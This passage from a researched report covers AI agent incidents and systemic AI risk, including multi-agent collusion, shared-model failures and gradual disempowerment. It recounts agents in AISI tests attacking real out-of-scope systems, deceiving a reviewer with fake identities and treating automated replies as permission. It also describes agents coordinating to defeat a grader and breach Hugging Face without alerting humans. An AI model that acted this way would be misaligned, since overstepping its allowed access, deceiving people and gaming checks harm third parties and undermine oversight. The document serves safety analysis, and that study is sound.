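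In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 runs with Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These proportions are only a rough guide because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

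AISI had made some mistakes in setting up the test. In a number of runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so these errors do not fully explain the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI also could not say for certain whether or when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

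The incident required a capability, a propensity and an affordance together. The agents were skilled at hacking and deception, they kept going when the permitted routes failed, and they had an open internet connection. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A new model then completed the combination without any new permissions. Evaluators therefore need to recheck nearly complete combinations whenever the model changes, even if its access stays the same.

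### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a full simulation that could not affect real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people will later install.

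AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, in some cases despite noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. A company that relies on an agent to request permission should therefore make sure that any reply other than explicit approval counts as a refusal.

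The main limitation is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might behave better because it is being tested or worse because nothing real is at stake. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for a less orthodox approach.

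The difference between 29.2% and 6.3% is also hard to interpret. A model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds, so the figures mix propensity with capability. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero because it did not try or because it lacked the skill. Propensity probably explains part of the difference, however, because AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models.

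OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in OpenAI's tests of realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI also tested whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The results were 48.2% for Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account.

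Both sets of results could be correct. A model may stay within bounds in an office and exceed them in a hacking exercise, so a single score for "propensity" would be misleading. OpenAI designed its scope test after the Hugging Face breach, and developers can more easily correct a failure they have already seen. AISI also used earlier incidents to design its simulation, and concluded that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

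### What the tests mean for ordinary use

In both tests, AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking activity. In the July test, it had also opened the internet connection, and it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the agents. A general security alert revealed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

The public does not get the models in this form. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour AISI saw in the simulation, so 29.2% is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody during ordinary work. After the July incident, AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

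Still, the results show that training alone did not reliably keep these models within bounds, so more depends on the other safeguards. A classifier designed to detect hacking would probably miss a bank's agent exceeding its task by permitted means, such as by installing a change nobody had asked for. AISI thinks isolation and live monitoring may also be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

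The risk is more immediate when people such as developers' own staff and outside testers use models without the usual protections. AISI now warns that harm may come from capable agents in these settings as well as from misuse of public models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, both during development and before release, the company must guard against severe cyber harm from malicious users and from unauthorised action by the model itself.

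## AI systems that interact

AI systems that interact can cause harm together even when each one does what its owner wants. They can also interact when nobody intended them to. In AISI's July test, some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left on the internet.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recalls a harmless case from 2011, in which two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen, who spotted the price, worked out the rules. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, probably because that seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the rival after making a sale. A test of either program by itself would have found no fault, but together they raised the price by about 27%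 with each full round of updates. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. They then put both in the same simulated traffic. Models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but following each convention more exactly would not have solved the problem, because the two cars needed a way to agree on a side.

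In a *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Every agent still has a reason to take more, because it keeps all of its extra catch and shares the loss with the other four. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on shared fishing, grazing and pollution problems. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

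*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms others. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that margins then rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with two stations. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. Assad and colleagues had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so the evidence is indirect.

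Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents have to act in a split second. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, some of which work in similar ways.

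*Information asymmetries* and problems of *commitment and trust* can prevent agents from reaching agreements that would benefit everybody. For example, one company's agent may try to sell a used van to another company's agent. The seller's agent knows that the van is in good condition, but the buyer's agent cannot rely on its word, so the sale falls through. Agents that could bind themselves to tell the truth might do better, but binding commitments are also risky, because an agent committed to retaliating may do so after a false alarm.

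*Network effects* and *destabilising dynamics* come from the connections between agents. The textbook's price rose through a feedback loop in which each program reacted to the other. Errors can also build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles, then asked it factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%, a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which an editor who checked only one rewrite might well accept. Agents that run on the same model are also prone to common-cause failures.

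*Selection pressures* and *emergent agency* change what a group does over time. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game over several generations, with later agents inheriting the strategies of successful ones. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout, while groups of GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined. The models had similar abilities at the start, so a test of ability would not have predicted the difference. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has.

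The last factor, *multi-agent security*, covers attacks on groups of agents. In one simulation, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If every affected agent passes an instruction to one new agent per round, the instruction reaches a million agents in 20 rounds. Such an attack is deliberate misuse, but an accidental error could spread the same way.

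### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an explanation of such accidents long before AI agents existed. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have serious accidents occasionally, however careful their operators are. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in.

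Perrow thought the problem was the combination of complexity and tight coupling, as in a nuclear plant. By contrast, a university is complex, but a timetable error can wait a few days, and a dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail.

Interactions between AI agents could also disrupt bank payments. Suppose one bank's agent resends any payment that the other bank has not confirmed within a second. The other bank's agent delays confirmations when traffic is heavy, to avoid overloading its computers. Both rules are sensible. But on a busy morning, a few late confirmations cause payments to be sent again, the extra traffic delays more confirmations, and within minutes neither bank can process anything. Engineers at each bank would see their own agent following its instructions.

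The theory implies that a new safeguard can also create risk, because it adds parts that can interact. For example, a second agent that watches the first and restarts it after a delay might make the congestion worse.

Perrow's critics have two main objections. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained teams have run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. Others complain that Perrow never explained how to measure complexity or coupling, so anyone can describe a system as complex after it has failed.

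### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set it to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

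This passing back and forth counted as volume. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then double the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program tries to sell 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price steadied and then began to rise.

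The sequence of trades is well established because regulators had detailed records. The high-frequency programs did not have to malfunction for the crash to happen. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

The cause is less certain. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the large order made up only 1.3% of that day's volume and that the firm sold more than half of it while prices were recovering. Markets had also been nervous all day about Greek debt. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. If they did contribute, misuse was a partial cause of the best-known accident between algorithms.

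Perrow's idea of tight coupling fits the crash well. Futures fell too fast for people to diagnose the problem, and the decline ended when a safeguard paused trading for five seconds. But this is only one event, and buyers might have returned without the pause. Perrow's idea of complexity is harder to test, since nobody had measured how complex the market was beforehand. The practical lesson for designers of payment agents is that a forced pause can work even if nobody has predicted which interaction will go wrong.

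### Experiments with language models

The programs in the flash crash followed fairly simple rules. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see earlier prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the agents could not talk to each other.

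With a production cost of 1, two sellers who each choose the best response to the other's price would both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price, and earn roughly 50% more profit. With one version of the instructions, the GPT-4 agents settled close to the monopoly price. With another, which added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units, they charged less but still more than the competitive price. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war.

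No single-agent test would have revealed this. When GPT-4 was tested as the only seller, it found the most profitable price, which looks like good performance. The dependence on wording is also a practical concern, because a shopkeeper who writes an innocent instruction could raise prices without knowing it.

The result may not fully apply to real shops, because the experiment had two sellers, stable demand and no new competitors, all of which make high prices easier to maintain. The German petrol study, which involved real customers but different software, supports the result and found the largest effect in markets with two sellers. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for concern about markets with few sellers, and a much weaker one about markets with dozens.

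Small simulations have other limits. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tested showed some escalation. But models may behave differently when real lives are at stake, and real governments have advisers, face delays and can phone each other. Hammond and colleagues note the general difficulty of making a simulation realistic enough to predict anything yet simple enough to study. Most of these experiments also used models that are now several generations old. Newer evidence comes from an accident that involved far more agents than any of these studies of pricing, fishing or war.

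### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as Anthropic did in its security tests.

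*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks posted a request for ideas on an internal service that the agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

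The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to defeat this grader. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI was not running any such check, and that the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags.

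One agent did much of the coordinating and sent hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers, kept shared tools running and introduced signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid getting in each other's way. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the group. For example, several set up scripts to report on the grading process after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running.

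On 10 July, an agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face on the message board. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live data-processing system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

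Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and made its own role public on 21 July.

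### Why the agents attacked

At first, the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to their test, an explanation that Fortune (2026) reported in late July. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it.

The investigators based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system classified the main motive as the grader for about 60 agents and as solutions or earlier records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

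The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had been searching only for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the incentive by keeping answers off the internet. That would not have worked for an agent whose task had no answer.

The investigation had other limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. Hammond and colleagues warn that checking one AI system with another works only if the two do not cooperate.

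### What a scenario about one agent would have missed

A scenario about a single agent would have covered much of what happened. It might describe a skilled hacking model that receives an impossible task, keeps trying, gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company. On 8 May, two months before the attack, an OpenAI agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet. The models in Irregular's tests reached real companies without any help from other agents. The scenario would have led to recommendations for solvable tasks, a closed network, live monitoring and a rule for stopping the test, any of which might have prevented the attack or ended it sooner.

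It would have underestimated how quickly a discovery can spread. Suppose that a lone agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a usable credential. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Without a message board, only one or two agents would have the credential, but with a board all 1,200 can use it. The true figure would differ because copies of one model do not search independently, but a test of one agent would almost certainly have found nothing.

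Agents on the message board risked failing their own tasks to benefit others, whereas the scenario would also have assumed that agents avoid such risks. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with more computing budget left, so the work continued after the first agent ended.

The agents also seem to have shown less restraint because of how other agents behaved. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join. Another reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents sometimes asked the board for permission when they should have asked a person. This worked well once, when another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But a search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

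Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, switched to a clean copy of the service and resumed testing on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. The managers in charge of incident response had not realised how significant the communication between agents was.

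A scenario about a group of agents would have listed those messages as a hazard in themselves. It would have included questions about how many agents can run at once, what they can all write to, and who can stop the whole test rather than one agent. A bank whose agents share a log or a task list could ask the same questions.

It is still unclear how much the cooperation added. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things no single agent could have, including the reports sent after submission. But they saw no sign by 13 July that it had found a general way to fool the grader, and they could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving the same impossible tasks to agents in a sealed copy of the system, with and without a message board, and counting how many attack something outside their task.

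## Effects that appear only at the scale of a sector or society

AI systems can also fail together without communicating. If a hundred companies rely on one model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Widespread use can cause harm even when every system works, because small losses build up over years or because one problem leaves people less able to deal with the next.

### Many firms, one model

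Suppose 100 firms use AI to process payments, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. An average of one firm fails each day whether the firms use 100 unrelated models or all depend on the same one, but the pattern of failures is very different.

| | 100 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms down each day | 1 | 1 |
| Days when no firm is down | 37% | 99% |
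| Days when at least 10 firms are down | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Days when all 100 firms are down | Practically never | 1 in 100 |

Firms that share a model would look safer most of the time. But a hundred failures on one day do much more harm than a hundred spread over several months, because a shopper can pay with another card when one firm fails but not when all of them do.

If half the firms moved to a second, unrelated model, all 100 would be down on only 1 day in 10,000, but 50 would be down on about 2 days in every 100. Outages would be twice as frequent and usually half as large, which is probably better if the other 50 firms can handle the most urgent payments.

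A firm choosing a model has little reason to consider the risk that many firms will fail at once. Suppose a shared model fails on 0.5% of days, while the alternatives fail on 1%. Each firm halves its own failures by choosing the shared model, but if every firm does so, the country faces a complete outage once every 200 days on average. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would.

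The best-known precedent, which did not involve AI, occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was out of proportion to their number. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

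An AI developer could probably withdraw a faulty model more easily, since most customers use it over the internet. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. But restoring the old model would not undo what agents running on the new one had already done, and the banks would still have faulty payment software.

Financial authorities have started to examine this kind of dependence. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported that authorities lack some of the data they need to track firms' use of AI.

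### Different models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers protects a sector only if their models fail in different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often models make the same errors. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

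Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought both to be safe and compared their answers would have caught almost none of those errors.

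*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable because unforeseeable events surprise every forecaster. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes of certain questions.

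*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement between models is too much depends on what we compare it with. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will succeed or fail together 68% of the time. But if 80% of the questions are easy and the rest are very hard, they may succeed or fail together every time, even though neither has influenced the other.

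This is a reasonable criticism of claims about *why* models agree. It matters less to a bank, which suffers the same outage whether its two models fail because they share training data or because the problem is hard for both. The cause still affects the remedy. A model trained on different data might avoid an error that came from the data, but a problem that is hard for every model may need a person to handle it, or a rule that limits the damage.

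These studies also measured wrong answers, not breakdowns. A second supplier with its own computers gives good protection if the first supplier's computers lose power, but much less if both suppliers' models get a rounding rule wrong. A scenario about shared dependence should therefore specify the kind of failure.

Kim and colleagues used a simulated job market to test the effect on applicants. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top 25%. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). If all 20 used one model, they would invite the same people, and 75% would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random from the set of models, about 20% got no interview. The total number of interviews is the same in each case.

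Rejection by every firm can be fair, since some applicants are unsuited to the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that a shared model can help applicants on average, because the successful ones get more offers to choose from. But if every firm uses the model, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. Firms could use different models without making worse decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different results for particular people.

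### Harm that accumulates

Some harms build up without any obvious event such as an outage. Suppose AI agents take over nearly all payment repairs at a bank, and each year the bank loses 10% of the engineers who can still do the work by hand. No single year's loss looks alarming, but after ten years about 35% of these engineers are left, and after twenty about 12%. A fault that they would once have repaired within hours might then stop payments for a week.

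Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, such as the sudden loss of control of a very capable AI system. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, less severe harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

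According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), Kasirzadeh's main example is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. An investigator who examined only the final trigger would miss most of the cause, and a law that counts only the harm from a "single incident" would also leave most of it out.

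Chin treats the 2010 flash crash as a small precedent, because the collapse was sudden but the shift to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. Other accumulating harms may have no trigger. Chin gives the example of carbon emissions from data centres, which do damage continuously.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control of their future without a final shock. No AI system has to plot against anyone, and each may do exactly what its owner asks. The argument has six steps:

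1. The economy, culture and governments now broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so cannot neglect them completely.
3. If AI does this work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.
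4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Companies already test which content is most addictive, and AI could search for such content much faster.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may eventually be unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

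Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with figures from the United States, where wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. They also point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

The oil comparison is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people built when the state needed their taxes may therefore survive for at least some decades after that need has gone. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many countries, although few of them work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and that no country has yet tried to do without nearly all human work.

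The third step depends on AI replacing people, not just helping them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that earlier machines mostly made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, but they expect AI to compete with people in almost every kind of mental work. Evidence up to December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, so this step is still a prediction.

If AI takes most jobs, the most obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it protects citizens from the economy by making them more vulnerable to the state.

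People might not notice that they were losing control over decisions while they were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. The economy could keep growing in both cases.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička mainly objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. Their accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, he argues, but none that would slow the process. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are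 highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform around the world, because he thinks the EU's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of its economy could lead to quite different results from those in the United States.

His criticism is a little too strong in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to overcome much of it. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. They also suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests.

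Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed evidence. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, which fits the view that resistance to a profitable technology tends to fail. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His objection is a good reason to add branches to these scenarios, including some in which resistance succeeds, but it does not show that the original branch is impossible.

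### Harms that make each other worse

Two harms can do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) builds on this idea. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues only that three claims are plausible enough to investigate: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the result much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe.

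Suppose a country has 30 teams that can restore large computer systems. Repairing the faulty change at the banks takes 20 of them, and a serious failure at the country's hospitals would also take 20. The country has enough teams for either problem alone, but if both happen in the same week, it is ten teams short, and some patients or shops must wait. Separate estimates for the banks and the hospitals would not include the harm from this delay.

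Bales similarly concentrates on harms that weaken a society's ability to respond to others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people could protect themselves from the effects, for example with private healthcare, and so have less reason to do anything about them.
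- False information could make it hard for people to agree on what the problem is.

He then suggests three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands. People could hand over most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output rather than wellbeing. Or an AI system could seize power more easily because institutions were already too weak to stop it.

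Bales's list includes harms from deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, but also accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. An analysis of misuse alone might cover a cyberattack well but miss an accident that had already exhausted the emergency teams.

Bales openly leaves out much of what could go right. AI might increase the demand for some kinds of work, make governments more effective or improve the detection of false information. Harms can also partly offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade a government to regulate AI and so prevent something worse. We can use his method to find ways things could go badly, but not to judge whether good or bad interactions are more likely.

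### Where such a scenario starts and who could stop it

A harm scenario needs a starting point, people who could intervene, and signs that would show whether it is happening. These are much easier to specify for shared dependence than for the other two mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Where it starts | Who could stop it | What would show it is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dependence | A developer releases a faulty version of a model that many banks use | The developer, by updating a few banks at a time, or a regulator that requires a backup | More payments depend on one model, and different banks' systems miss the same test faults |
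| Accumulation | No obvious point, so the writer has to choose one | Governments, probably several together, through taxes and rules on which decisions need a person | People earn a smaller share of national income, and AI systems spend more money without approval |
| Harms that worsen each other | Two problems need the same staff or money | Emergency planners, by keeping spare capacity | Backlogs grow, and exercises with two emergencies at once go badly |

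Chin describes gradual loss of control in the usual form of hazard, event and consequence. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose autonomy. But this event could take decades, and the hazard is what customers want to buy. Chin concludes that most safeguards would have to come later in the pathway, in how a society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income. A developer alone can do little about either.

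Governments would not find it easy to stop gradual disempowerment either. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Limiting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, and the temptation to evade the limits would grow with the value of those benefits.

Gradual disempowerment is a long process, so a scenario is easier to write if it covers only one step. For example, suppose that several large banks let AI agents decide on business loans, and most of their loan officers leave. Some years later, the agents stop lending to an entire region, and nobody at the banks knows enough to explain or reverse the decision. This scenario leaves out most of the argument for gradual disempowerment, but it has a beginning, and the banks could act on it. They could prevent the harm by keeping some experienced loan officers, and watch for it by counting how often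 a person successfully overrules an agent.

### Too vague to test?

Critics can object that accounts of large-scale harm fit almost any outcome and so predict very little. This is a serious problem for gradual disempowerment. If people become poor, that looks like absolute disempowerment, and if they become rich, their wealth may hide relative disempowerment.

The remedy is to say beforehand what evidence would count against each step. If AI agents do most of a country's office work for ten years, but workers' share of income stays near 60% and governments remain as responsive to voters as before, the third step is probably wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These measure human influence only indirectly. Laws, for instance,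 can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

A related objection is that such scenarios blame AI for wider social change. Workers' share of income could fall because of trade or weaker unions, and people could lose trust in governments for many reasons. Researchers can partly separate the causes by comparing places or occupations that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. This works best for local effects, because if AI changes a whole country's politics, there may be no unaffected group to use for comparison.

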